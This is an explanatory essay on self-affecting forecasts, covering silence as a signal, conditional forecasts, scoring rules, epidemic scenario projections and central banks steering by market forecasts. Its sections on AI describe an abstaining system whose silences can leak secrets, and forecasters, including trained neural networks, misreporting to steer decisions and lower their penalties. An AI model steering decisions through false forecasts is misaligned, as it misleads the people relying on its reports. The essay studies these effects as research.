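None of this work helps with the outbreak example, because Mahrous and Di Pietro assume that a stable model exists. A forecast of "outbreak" comes true only one time in ten and a forecast of "no outbreak" one time in five, so the only prediction set that reaches 90% lists both outcomes and adds no information.

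## Is declining to forecast a way out?

A forecaster who says nothing cannot announce a wrong number, but people respond to silence too, especially if they know in which cases she stays silent. Abstaining is therefore one more possible report, with its own effect on the outcome.

Suppose the forecaster in the outbreak example gives an accurate forecast whenever one exists and otherwise declines. No accurate forecast exists here, so she declines. If the authority infers nothing from this, it takes no action, and the chance of an outbreak is 80%.

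Now suppose the authority knows her rule. It can infer from her silence that the risk is at least 50% without restrictions and below 50% with them, because that is the only case in which no forecast is accurate. It then imposes restrictions, and the risk is 10%.

In the second case, silence has the same effect as a forecast of 80%, but the authority has not heard anything false. It infers from the silence what the risk is with and without restrictions, and that inference is still true after it restricts. A hospital that knows both the forecaster's rule and the authority's can plan accordingly. If restrictions cut every city's risk to an eighth, a city she says nothing about had a risk of 50% to 100% before restrictions and has one of about 6% to 13% after them.

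An authority that doesn't know the rule, and judges silence by what followed it last time, may never settle on a response. It sees outbreaks in 80% of the cities where the forecaster stayed silent, so it starts to restrict after silence. Outbreaks then follow silence only 10% of the time, so it concludes that silence is harmless and stops restricting. A forecaster who retrains on the latest data falls into the same cycle. The authority can escape it by keeping separate records for the cities it restricted and those it did not.

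Heitzig's method for choosing a set of probabilities accounts for how people respond to a refusal to forecast. In the outbreak example, his answer is "10% or 80%" however the authority interprets a refusal. But in the founder example, if investors took a refusal as encouragement, so that her startup had an 85% chance, his interval would be 85% to 90% instead of 10% to 40%.

### Why people may take silence as bad news

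Economists have an argument, often called unravelling, that silence reveals bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who may stay silent about how many apples a box holds but may not lie. Buyers know that he knows the number. If he says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples he could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if he says "at least six", they can conclude that it holds exactly six.

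Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about his product to show. The buyer's strategy is "extreme skepticism", which assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

The same thing can happen with forecasts if the forecaster wants people to expect a low risk. Suppose five resort towns know their own outbreak risks, which are 5%, 25%, 45%, 65% and 85%, and visitors stay away in proportion to the risk they expect. If all five towns keep quiet, visitors assume the average, 45%. The towns at 5% and 25% do better by publishing their risks. The other three now average 65%, so the town at 45% publishes too. The last two average 75%, so the town at 65% publishes, and visitors know that the silent town is the one at 85%.

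This process depends on visitors rewarding every improvement in the news, whereas an authority with a threshold rewards only improvements that cross it. Suppose the towns care only about avoiding restrictions, and the authority restricts any town whose risk it puts at 50% or more. If all five keep quiet, it assumes 45% for each and restricts none of them, so no town gains by publishing. But if the authority takes silence as bad news, the three safest towns publish and the other two stay silent. Those two average 75%, so the authority is right to restrict them. Either interpretation of silence is correct if everyone expects it.

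### When silence gives little away

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but people often don't know whether a forecaster has an estimate. Suppose there are 100 towns, 20 at each of the five risk levels, and half the towns at each level have no estimate. Visitors cannot tell these 50 from towns that are withholding one. The informed towns at 65% and 85% can keep quiet, and visitors assume a risk of about 54% for any silent town. The informed towns at 45% still publish, because 45% is lower than 54%.

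Silence is also a weak signal if forecasters are often silent for other reasons, such as cost or a shortage of staff. Milgrom's result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect withholding. Suppose 30 cities have an 80% risk and no accurate forecast, while 70 have a 30% risk and an accurate forecast of 30%. If the forecaster is silent only about the 30, an authority that knows this restricts them all. If she is also silent about 46 of the 70, the average risk in the silent cities falls just below 50%, and an authority that cannot tell them apart restricts none of them.

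A forecast is also harder to check than a seller's count of apples, because one outbreak cannot show whether the risk was 45% or 85%. A dishonest town could therefore publish a low figure instead of keeping quiet. In Grossman's model, sellers whose quality buyers cannot verify offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a breakdown. A town could similarly promise refunds if an outbreak comes, which would cost the riskiest towns the most.

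### Silence as a fixed rule

A forecaster who wants people to infer nothing from her silence can make it a rule never to forecast any event of a given kind. The rule is simple and gives her no say in which cities the authority restricts, but it also keeps her from publishing forecasts that would have been accurate.

| Forecaster's rule | What the authority does | Expected outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
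| Never forecast | Assumes the average risk of 45% and restricts no city | 45 |
| Silent only where no forecast is accurate, and the authority doesn't know this | Restricts no city | 45 |
| Silent only where no forecast is accurate, and the authority knows this | Restricts the 30 silent cities | 24 |

If the average risk were 50% or more, the fixed rule would lead the authority to restrict every city, including the safe ones.

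### Sealed forecasts

The forecaster can also leave her forecast with a notary in a sealed envelope, to be opened after the event. If the authority ignores the envelope, a sealed forecast of 80% is accurate, like any private forecast, and proper scoring rules work as usual.

People can still react to the envelope without seeing the forecast inside. If the forecaster seals only the forecasts that would be wrong once announced, an authority that knows this will restrict as soon as it learns that an envelope exists, and the accurate sealed forecast is then 10%. If she seals every forecast, the envelope no longer gives this away, but her policy has the same drawback as a fixed rule of silence.

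Some AI researchers have proposed asking an oracle how likely an event would be if nobody learned the answer. Heitzig objects that this premise is false as soon as someone reads the answer, so the forecast describes a situation that doesn't exist. Sealing the forecast from everyone until it is too late to use makes the premise true. This is a good way to test a forecaster, but it doesn't help a city decide what to do.

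### The word "tornado"

The best-known case of official silence in American forecasting had a different motive. In 1884 and 1885 John Finley, a sergeant in the Army Signal Corps, which then produced the country's weather forecasts, issued 57 experimental tornado alerts. According to *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center* (Corfidi, 1999), a ban on the word "tornado" kept his predictions from the public after 1886. The chief signal officer thought that the fear a prediction caused "would eventually be greater than that which results from the tornado itself".

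He thought that people's reaction to the forecasts would do more harm than the storms. He was not worried that the forecasts would defeat themselves, since a tornado comes whether or not people take shelter. The Weather Bureau, which took over forecasting in 1890, kept the ban for similar reasons and because its officials doubted that they could forecast accurately for such small areas. The bureau's Oklahoma director believed that damp storm shelters had killed more people than all tornadoes had. Forecasters could still mention "destructive" local storms, as they did on the morning of a deadly tornado in St. Louis in 1896.

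Accounts differ on when the ban ended. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Forecasters Were Once Banned From Using the Word “Tornado”* says that the bureau forbade or strongly discouraged the word at various points until 1950. Corfidi dates the end of the ban to 1938 but adds that forecasters still issued very few tornado forecasts in the 1940s, because district offices thought the public did not understand them. Some communities had come close to panic over rumours.

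Two tornadoes at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma are the clearest evidence of what a warning could do. The first struck without warning on 20 March 1948, causing more than $10 million in damage and several injuries. Investigators concluded that nobody could have forecast it with the methods of the day (*First tornado forecast*, Physics Today, 2016). Five days later two officers at the base, Fawbush and Miller, saw similar weather and forecast another tornado. It came that evening and caused $6 million in damage but no injuries. Corfidi attributes the lack of injuries at least partly to the base's preparations. Two storms are too few to show how much the warning helped.

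As long as the bureau never issued tornado forecasts, its silence gave residents no information about whether a storm was coming, and little reason to think that the forecasters knew anything. Officials did worry about what people would infer about the bureau itself. In July 1950 its chief told staff not to say "We are not permitted to issue tornado forecasts" in interviews after storms, because this implied that the bureau was unwilling or unable to make them.

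In March 1952, after tornadoes in Alabama, Arkansas and Georgia, word leaked that air force forecasters had warned military bases in the region but not the public. The air force then banned its staff from releasing forecasts to the public, which drew more attention to the forecasts and increased the pressure on the Weather Bureau. That same month the bureau set up its own unit and issued its first public tornado bulletin. Its second bulletin, on 21 March, and a later update correctly covered much of an outbreak that still killed 204 people. Corfidi thinks poor communications and preparation were partly to blame for the deaths.

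### An AI that withholds its answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a system with a rule for when to withhold an answer. One part of the system predicts and another decides what to release. The designers first name a harmful event. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the chance of that event if it gives the answer and if it outputs "noprediction" instead. It withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds of the event by a set margin or more.

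The log-odds of a chance p are ln(p/(1 − p)). With a margin of 1 on this scale, the system may give an answer that raises the chance of harm from 10% to about 23%, or from 1% to about 2.7%, but not much further.

This rule does not apply merely because no accurate forecast exists. In that case, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing a number whose error is about as small as possible. In the outbreak example, that number is just under 50%. Suppose the harmful event is an outbreak, the margin is 1 and the system considers answering "49.9%".

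| How the authority responds to "noprediction" | Chance of an outbreak if the system abstains | Chance if it answers "49.9%" | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 80% | 80% | 0 | The system answers |
| Restricts | 10% | 80% | 3.6 | The system abstains |

If the authority does nothing after an abstention, silence leaves the city at an 80% risk. The rule only blocks answers that are worse than silence, so the system releases a forecast that is 30 points too low and also leaves the risk at 80%, even though an answer of "50%" would have cut it to 10%.

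Bengio and colleagues intend their rule for settings in which withholding an answer is the cautious choice and leads to inaction, and they note that settings where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. Abstaining is risky in the outbreak example because inaction endangers the city.

The effects of answers that each pass the test may also add up. If six answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 and the effects are additive, the chance of harm rises from 1% to about 17%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the effect of the whole series of answers, compared with never answering, and say that designers must check separately whether the system meets it.

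Users who know the rule can also learn from an abstention. Suppose a user asks whether a method for making a poison would work. An answer would raise the chance of an attack to 20%, while an abstention would leave it at 1% if the user inferred nothing from it. Answering would therefore raise the log-odds by 3.2 compared with abstaining, so the system abstains. But if the user knows that the system answers such questions when the method is useless, he can infer from "noprediction" that the method works, and the chance after an abstention might be 15%. The system's estimate should take this into account. The difference is then only 0.35, so under the rule the system would release the answer. To keep the secret, it would have to decline every question of this kind, including those about useless methods.

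## Can the forecaster report how the outcome depends on the forecast?

The forecaster can do this in two ways. She can publish the response function: "If we announce less than 50%, the risk will be 80%. If we announce 50% or more, it will be 10%." Or she can publish a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of the event under each action people might take: "80% without restrictions, 10% with them." The conditional forecast stays true whatever the authority does after reading it.

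To write out the response function, the forecaster has to know both the authority's threshold and the effect of restrictions. The function also describes how the authority reacts to a number announced alone, and an authority that has read the function may react differently. The function is most useful to someone deciding what to announce, such as the head of a health agency, who could see from it that no number will be accurate and that any number from 50% up will cut the risk to 10%.

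To make the conditional forecast, the forecaster needs to know only how restrictions affect the risk. A hospital cannot use it to plan hiring until the authority decides whether to restrict, but can then read off the right figure. If the authority restricts and hears only that the risk is now 10%, it may lift the restrictions, and the risk will return to 80%. With both figures, it knows that the 10% depends on keeping the restrictions.

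The forecaster no longer says what will happen, and if she tries to, the old problem returns. Suppose she adds that there is a 90% chance the authority will restrict. The overall risk is then 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 17%, and an authority that bases its decision on the overall risk will not restrict, contrary to her forecast.

### When a correct conditional forecast must exist

Boeken and colleagues call a forecast of a single probability correct if it is self-consistent. A conditional forecast gives a probability for each action, and they compare each one with the chance of the event given that action and the forecast's announcement. The forecast is observationally correct if it is right for every action people might take after hearing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the actions they will certainly not take.

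In the Covid-19 example from the first section, where social distancing decides whether many people are infected, no single number is accurate. Suppose instead that the forecaster gives the chance of many infections under each policy, and policy makers choose the policy with the lower chance. If she writes "100% without distancing, 0% with it", they impose distancing, and both numbers are right.

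This works because the forecast affects infections only through the choice of policy. Once we know the policy, the forecast makes no further difference, which Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance. Their first theorem uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A correct conditional forecast is guaranteed exactly when every chain of arrows from the forecast to the outcome passes through the action. The correct entries are then the chances of the event under each action.

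The proof that the condition is necessary uses an outcome that makes every possible conditional forecast wrong. Suppose there is a second chain of arrows from the forecast to the outcome that bypasses the action, and the authority decides on restrictions by tossing a coin. Suppose also that, with or without restrictions, the risk is 10% if "80%" appears anywhere in the conditional forecast and 80% otherwise. A forecast that contains "80%" is then wrong wherever it gives that figure, and any other forecast is wrong in every entry.

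Real cases are rarely this extreme. The theorem shows only that the diagram alone cannot guarantee a correct conditional forecast when there is a second route. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

### Fear, hidden causes and vague actions

Publishing the risk without restrictions can also change that risk by frightening people. Suppose some residents stay at home in response, so that the true risk is 80% minus half the published figure. Publishing 80% would then make the true risk 40%. Because this response is smooth, the forecaster can instead publish an accurate figure, 53.3%.

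If the residents share a threshold, the forecaster may have no accurate figure to publish for the risk without restrictions. Suppose they all stay at home when that figure is 50% or more, and staying at home cuts the risk from 80% to 30%. If she publishes 50% or more, the risk will be 30%, and if she publishes less than 50%, it will be 80%. She can solve this by giving separate risks for residents staying at home and residents not doing so.

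| | Residents go out | Residents stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 80% | 30% |
| Restrictions | 10% | 5% |

All four entries stay true, but the forecaster has to know more to write them, and a hospital has to find out more to use them.

The published figures can also be wrong if a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome, which the theorem assumes does not happen. Suppose half the cities have crowded hospitals, and their risk of an outbreak is 90% without restrictions and 15% with them. In the other half, the risks are 70% and 5%. The averages are still 80% and 10%. If the authority sees the hospital reports and restricts only the crowded half, outbreaks follow in 15% of the restricted cities and 70% of the others, so both published figures are wrong for the groups they seem to describe. If a more alarming forecast led the authority to restrict every city, the 10%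 figure would be right. The forecaster needs separate figures for the two kinds of city, which she can give only if she sees the reports too.

The listed actions may also be too vague. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what he would order. The forecast can still influence his choice of dish. Similarly, an authority that reads "10% with restrictions" may feel safe enough to enforce them loosely, which leaves the risk at 40%. The forecaster would need to distinguish strict restrictions from loose ones. Hudson shows that the reader can search a longer list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half contains the better action. For 1,000 actions this takes about ten comparisons.

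### Defying the response function

A conditional forecast cannot predict a defier's own choice, because it reduces to "if he goes left, he goes left." The forecaster could instead publish the defier's response function: "If I say left, he will go right, and if I say right, he will go left." This kind of report correctly describes Ismael's box, which responds only to the colour it receives.

A person can respond to the published function as well as to the forecast. Suppose the function gives "right" as his response to the forecast "left", and he reads it and then hears "left". If he goes right, the function was correct and the forecast was wrong, and if he goes left, the reverse is true. He cannot falsify both, but he can falsify any function the forecaster publishes by doing the opposite of what it gives for the forecast he hears. This works for all four possible functions, since each of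 the two announcements may lead to left or right. If the forecaster also published a description of how the person responds to functions, the person could defy that too.

The authority in the outbreak example cannot make the conditional forecast wrong just by choosing whether to impose restrictions, because the forecast is not about that choice. The authority would have to change the effect of the restrictions, for instance by enforcing them loosely.

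### Learning about the action nobody takes

If the authority always restricts high-risk cities, nobody sees what would have happened to them without restrictions, so the 80% entry could be badly wrong for years without anyone noticing.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that a forecaster generally cannot learn the effect of forecasts from past records if each forecast was a fixed function of the facts of the case. Suppose an agency announces an 80% risk of an outbreak for every crowded city and a 10% risk for every rural one. The authority restricts the crowded cities in response, and outbreaks follow in 10% of both kinds. A model in which every city has a 10% risk, whatever the forecast, fits this record perfectly. If the agency adopted that model, it would announce 10% everywhere, the authority would leave the crowded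 cities open, and 80% of them would have outbreaks.

The agency could solve this by announcing 10% for a few crowded cities chosen at random, which would show their risk without restrictions. But more of those cities would then have outbreaks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues raise a similar objection about lenders, who would have to assign interest rates to applicants at random. The decision to impose restrictions may also vary for reasons unrelated to the risk, such as when a holiday delays some authorities, and this variation can provide the same information without an experiment.

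A forecaster can also estimate the forecast's effect by comparing cities on either side of a threshold, as Perdomo, Britton and colleagues did with pupils in Wisconsin. This measures the effect only near the threshold, unless one assumes that the forecast's effect adds to the effects of the other facts.

A third possibility is that the forecast follows a more complicated formula than the outcome would if no forecast were made. Suppose that, without a forecast, the chance of an outbreak would rise in a straight line with population density, but the forecast formula also includes the square of density. If the squared term in the outcomes is half as large as the one in the forecasts, each extra percentage point in the forecast must add half a point to the chance of an outbreak. This inference depends on knowing that the direct effect of density is a straight line.

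Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on American census data on income, with simulated effects of the forecasts. When none of the three conditions held, giving a model the old forecasts as an extra input made its predictions worse. When at least one held, the extra input made the model reliable under a new forecasting system. This method requires an agency to keep its old forecasts with the data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also advise changing forecasts gradually, because conclusions become less reliable as new forecasts differ more from past ones.

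### Why an honest report may not pay

A forecaster who is paid for accuracy can be scored only on the action the decision maker takes, so she has a reason to influence the choice. In 2010 Othman and Sandholm gave an example in which one action has a 50% chance of success and a second has a 25% chance. The decision maker picks the action with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, he picks the first, and her expected squared-error penalty is 0.25. If she reports 20% for the first action and the truth for the second, he picks the second, and her expected penalty falls to about 0.19. Her false forecast is never tested, because nobody takes the first action.

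The forecaster gains because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike ensures that a decision maker who relies on one forecaster always picks the action he would prefer if he knew the truth.

In the outbreak example, the forecaster does best by leading the authority to restrict, since her penalty is 0.09 with restrictions and 0.16 without them. A small change in the numbers reverses this. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of dying is over 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. For them, the single forecast with the lowest expected penalty is exactly 70%, so none of them gets the extra care and 90% die.

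Conditional forecasts alone do not help these patients, because the forecaster can lower her penalty by misreporting. If she honestly reports "90% without extra care, 20% with it", the patients get the care and her penalty is 0.16. If she reports "90% without, 95% with", they don't get it and her penalty is 0.09.

The forecaster may also care about the decision itself, as a restaurant owner would about restrictions. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for such experts.

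### Four ways to pay for honesty

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues have the decision maker choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the action he took. Suppose the unit follows the better forecast for 95% of patients and does the opposite for 5%. The penalty for a patient in the rare group is then multiplied by 20. An honest forecaster expects a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 whichever treatment the unit favours, so she gains nothing by influencing its choice, and giving a false figure for either treatment raises her expected penalty.

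But the unit has to withhold care from 5% of the patients who need it, which raises the death rate among all patients who need it from 20% to 23.5%. Chen and colleagues prove that honest reports about every action require some chance of taking every action. As the decision maker makes that chance smaller, the most he may have to pay the forecasters grows without limit. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding this by paying experts to forecast something that everyone can observe whatever the decision, such as a blood test that indicates how a patient would respond to care.

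Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule works for every way in which people might respond to a conditional forecast, and they offer two remedies. In the first, the forecaster receives a share of the decision maker's success. If the unit pays her 1 for each patient who survives, she expects 0.8 when patients get the extra care and 0.1 when they don't, so she wants them to get it. This payment alone gives her no reason to report accurate figures, because forecasting a 60% risk of death without the care and 50% with it leads to the same care and the same payment as the truth. The unit therefore adds a bonus for accuracy, which it keeps smaller than 0.7, the difference between the two expected payments. If the bonus is at most 0.5, she can expect no more than 0.6 by advising against the care, but at least 0.8 by recommending it. She therefore still recommends the care, and the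 bonus gives her a reason to report the true 20% risk with it.

This requires the decision maker to put a number on every outcome and to know how far apart the actions are. Hudson objects that people often cannot say so exactly what they value, and that some outcomes may change their values or their ability to report them.

The second remedy is to remove the reward for choosing an easy case. The expected squared penalty is the forecaster's squared error plus a term that depends only on how unpredictable the outcome is. With many similar cases, the decision maker can estimate the squared error separately. Suppose the forecaster puts the risk of death with extra care at 50%, and 4 of 20 patients who receive that care die. The squared difference between the forecast and the observed death rate is 0.09. Subtracting 0.2 × 0.8/19, about 0.008, to allow for chance in so small a group gives an estimated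 squared error of 0.082.

An honest forecaster now expects a penalty of zero with either treatment, so she has no reason to steer the unit towards one of them. But a forecaster who falsely reports "90% without, 95% with" also expects a penalty of zero, because no patient gets the extra care and nobody can check the 95%. She no longer gains by lying, but for the lie to raise her expected penalty, the unit would again have to give each treatment to some patients.

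Hudson's method uses two forecasters and pays each according to how much more accurate she is than the other. The unit takes the more favourable of their two figures for each treatment and then chooses the better treatment. Suppose both report that 90% of patients die without the extra care and 95% die with it. The unit withholds the care, and the two tie. If one of them changes her 95% to the true 20%, the unit gives the care, and she beats her rival by 0.75², or about 0.56. Exaggerating also fails, because if one claims that only 5% die without the care, the unit withholds it and an honest rival beats her by 0.85², or about 0.72.

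Neither forecaster gains by influencing the choice anymore, because an action whose outcome is easier to predict helps both equally. In any equilibrium, the decision maker picks the best action and both forecasters report honestly about it. Hudson also proves that only this kind of competition achieves this result among rules that treat all outcomes alike, all actions alike and both forecasters alike. Unlike the method in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, it does not require the decision maker to take bad actions at random.

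The proof makes the strong assumption that both forecasters know the true chances. Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained for accuracy alone became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the others, and the user's results stopped improving early. Networks trained to compete did better on both counts. One version of the method also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, even when the two competing forecasts came from the same network.

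### Scenarios in climate and epidemics

Climate scientists already publish conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. Central banks also publish projections that assume a path for interest rates.

Epidemic modellers can limit their forecasts to a few weeks ahead, before new measures have had much effect, as Bracher and others did for Covid-19 in Germany and Poland, or they can look further ahead using scenarios. From February 2021 to November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 sets of projections, most of them with four scenarios that combined two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less contagious variant. Between four and nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each scenario. A similar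 European hub started in March 2022 and covered 32 countries, according to *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*.

In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) distinguish projections that miss because the scenario did not match what happened from projections that are wrong even though the scenario did match. They therefore judged the projections mainly on the weeks and scenarios closest to reality, 31% of the total. In half of the 14 sets of projections, an unanticipated variant made the scenarios obsolete, on average 22 weeks after the projections began.

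The teams' combined 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases 79% of the time, which is too low but much better than a typical single team's 40%. The combined projections were also more accurate than assuming that cases would stay at their current level. They were less accurate than ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, though those could use newer data. The hub did worst on the Delta wave of 2021. Its scenarios had covered the variant's contagiousness, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suspect that one of several causes was that people changed their behaviour when cases fell early that summer. The scenarios varied vaccination and contagiousness but not behaviour.

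Three of the sets included scenarios for stricter or looser restrictions, which are the closest to "80% without restrictions, 10% with them". Howerton and colleagues could not assess these scenarios because they lacked the data to tell which one reality had followed. They also point out that a decision about a measure depends on the difference between the scenarios with and without it, which their evaluation did not test.

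## What happens when a central bank steers by market forecasts of its own policy?

Investors' forecasts of inflation can all be accurate yet useless to the central bank that relies on them. A central bank raises interest rates to bring inflation down and cuts them to push it up. Its decisions can take a year or more to have their full effect, so it has to act on forecasts. Investors forecast inflation whenever they trade something whose value depends on it, but this means they also have to forecast what the bank will do.

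The same thing would happen in the outbreak example if the authority could restrict by degrees. Suppose it restricts every city with a risk above 10% just enough to bring the risk down to 10%. Forecasters who know this announce 10% for all these cities, and they are right. But an authority that knows only the forecasts cannot tell which cities need strict restrictions and which need hardly any, so it cannot carry out the policy that makes the forecasts right.

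Economists call this the circularity problem. Morris and Shin (2018) recall in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices* that Paul Samuelson compared it in 1994 to a monkey reacting to its own reflection in a mirror.

### When the bank holds the forecast at its target

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, studied a central bank that uses private inflation forecasts to guide policy. In their model, prices adjust slowly, and demand and supply both change unexpectedly. They looked for a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's forecasts are right on average given what they know, including how the bank responds.

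Under strict targeting, the bank does whatever is needed to keep the private forecast equal to its target. Bernanke and Woodford showed that this is typically inconsistent with the existence of a rational expectations equilibrium. To see why, suppose that the target is 2% and the forecast stays at 2% whatever happens. If the bank has no other information, it cannot tell a boom from a slump, so it sets the same interest rate in both. Inflation is then above 2% in the boom and below it in the slump, so investors who know which they are in would not forecast 2%, and the bank would fail to keep the forecast at its target.

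Their second finding is that looser rules, in which the bank responds to forecasts but does not insist that they equal the target, are particularly likely to allow many equilibria. Suppose interest rates are 5% and people expect 2% inflation, so borrowing costs about 3% after inflation. If they come to expect 4% for no good reason and the bank raises its rate only to 6%, borrowing costs about 2% after inflation. People borrow and spend more, which pushes inflation up and may confirm the new forecast.

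Woodford (2007), in *Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, describes another way a rule can leave the outcome open. If a bank promises only that inflation will be on target two or more years from now, the economy can get there by several paths. Inflation could go from 5% to 3% to 2%, or from 1% to 1.5% to 2%, and either path would keep the promise.

Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank may find useful information in private forecasts but must ultimately rely on a structural model, a set of equations describing how the economy works and how interest rates affect it.

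### How strongly should the bank respond?

The following illustration is much simpler than Bernanke and Woodford's model. Suppose inflation would be s if the bank did nothing, and the bank lowers it by a times the gap between the investors' forecast f and the 2% target. Investors know s and the bank's rule. An accurate forecast then satisfies

f = s − a(f − 2), so f − 2 = (s − 2)/(1 + a).

If inflation would otherwise be 6% and a is 1, investors forecast 4%, the bank lowers inflation by 2 points, and inflation is 4%. If a is 9, they forecast 2.4%, the bank lowers inflation by 3.6 points, and inflation is 2.4%. An accurate forecast exists for any strength of response because the response is continuous. But the stronger the response, the less the bank can learn about the shock from the forecast.

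A small gap matters because the bank can only read forecasts roughly. Market prices, for example, include a payment for bearing risk that the bank has to estimate. If the bank could read the gap exactly, it could multiply it by 1 + a to recover the shock. Suppose s − 2 has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the bank misreads the forecast by an error e that investors cannot foresee, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Inflation then misses the target by (s − 2)/(1 + a) − a·e. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points.

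| Strength of response (a) | Gap between forecast and target | Effect of the reading error on inflation | Miss from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Responding more strongly helps until a is a little below 4 and then makes things worse. When a is 20, the bank does no better than if it ignored the forecasts. Halving the reading error raises the best value of a only to about 5.6.

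The bank does better if it has its own information. Suppose its staff can estimate the shock with a typical error of 1 point and publish the estimate. The bank then offsets the estimated shock directly and uses the investors' forecast only to correct the staff's error. The best value of a falls to about 2.4, and the typical miss falls from 0.56 points to 0.38.

The bank could also ask private forecasters about s instead of f. A forecast of s does not depend on what the bank does, so the bank can respond to it fully. With the same reading error, inflation would typically miss its target by only 0.1 points. According to Woolsey's *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast* (2011), Bernanke and Woodford made a similar suggestion, that the central bank could put the private sector's forecasts of shocks into its own structural model and choose its policy from the result.

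Woolsey objects that this assumes one true model that all forecasters know. If that were so, the bank could hire one of them. In his view, nobody knows the true model, forecasters disagree, and the bank should combine its own forecast with theirs. The illustration has the same weakness, because its investors know s exactly and agree about what the bank's response will do.

### Letting the trades set policy

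The economist Scott Sumner wants markets to guide policy more directly. He wants the Fed to target nominal GDP, the total value of what a country produces at current prices. In Cato Unbound (2009), he recalls suggesting in 1995 that the Fed watch the price of a contract tied to future nominal GDP. He accepts that Bernanke and Woodford's criticism applies to this approach. If traders know that the Fed will correct any departure from the target, the price may stay at the target and give no early warning of trouble.

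Sumner's main proposal fixes the contract price and uses the amount of trading as the signal. In an example from *A Market-Driven Nominal GDP Targeting Regime* (Sumner, 2013), the Fed wants nominal GDP to grow by 3.65% a year. It offers to buy or sell any number of contracts at $1.0365, and each contract pays the ratio of next year's nominal GDP to this year's. A buyer makes 1.35 cents per contract if nominal GDP grows by 5%, and a seller makes 1.65 cents if it grows by 2%.

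Every trade also changes the monetary base, the total of currency and bank reserves held at the Fed. In Sumner's example, the Fed sells $1,000 of securities for each dollar of contracts that traders buy, and buys $1,000 of securities for each dollar of contracts they sell to it. Selling securities shrinks the base and slows spending, while buying them does the opposite. Traders who expect growth above the target keep buying contracts until the base has shrunk enough for the market as a whole to expect growth on target.

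This answers the circularity objection. In the illustration above, investors who know s trade until their own trades have moved inflation by s − 2 points. The forecast is always on target, but the bank doesn't have to infer anything from it, because the traders have already made the adjustment. Woolsey (2013) similarly says in *Index Futures Targeting the Circularity Problem* that circularity becomes a problem when a mechanical rule ties the bank's operations to movements in the contract's price.

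Sumner argues that such a market would have helped in 2008. Investors could see that spending was about to fall far short of what the Fed wanted, but they could not profit from this in a way that also corrected the Fed's policy. Nominal GDP fell by 4% between mid-2008 and mid-2009, the steepest fall since the Great Depression. He says investors would have sold his contracts until the money supply had grown enough to put expected growth back on target. This assumes that a larger monetary base would have raised spending even with interest rates close to zero, which many economists doubt.

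Two other designs avoid the need to read a price. Robert Hall proposed paying banks interest on their reserves at a rate that rises when prices are above target. In Sumner's version for nominal GDP, the Fed pays the rate on short-term government debt, say 4.5%, plus actual growth minus target growth. Banks that expect growth one point above target expect to earn 5.5%, so they hold more reserves and spending slows. Woolsey proposed that the central bank exchange money for nominal GDP contracts at a fixed price but otherwise set policy as it sees fit. If the central bank lets the economy slump, investors sell it many contracts and it loses money. Econlib compares the contracts to highway guardrails because they can be useful even if no one trades them.

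### An auction for each interest rate

According to Sumner, Bernanke and Woodford suggested that a central bank should ask the market which policy setting would put inflation on target, instead of what inflation will be. In 1997 Sumner proposed a way to do this, which amounts to collecting conditional forecasts from traders.

The Fed would ask traders how many contracts they would buy or sell at each possible interest rate. Suppose buyers outnumber sellers at 2%, because most traders think spending would grow too fast, and sellers outnumber buyers at 2.5%. If the two sides are roughly equal at 2.25%, the Fed sets that rate, carries out the trades submitted for it and cancels the rest.

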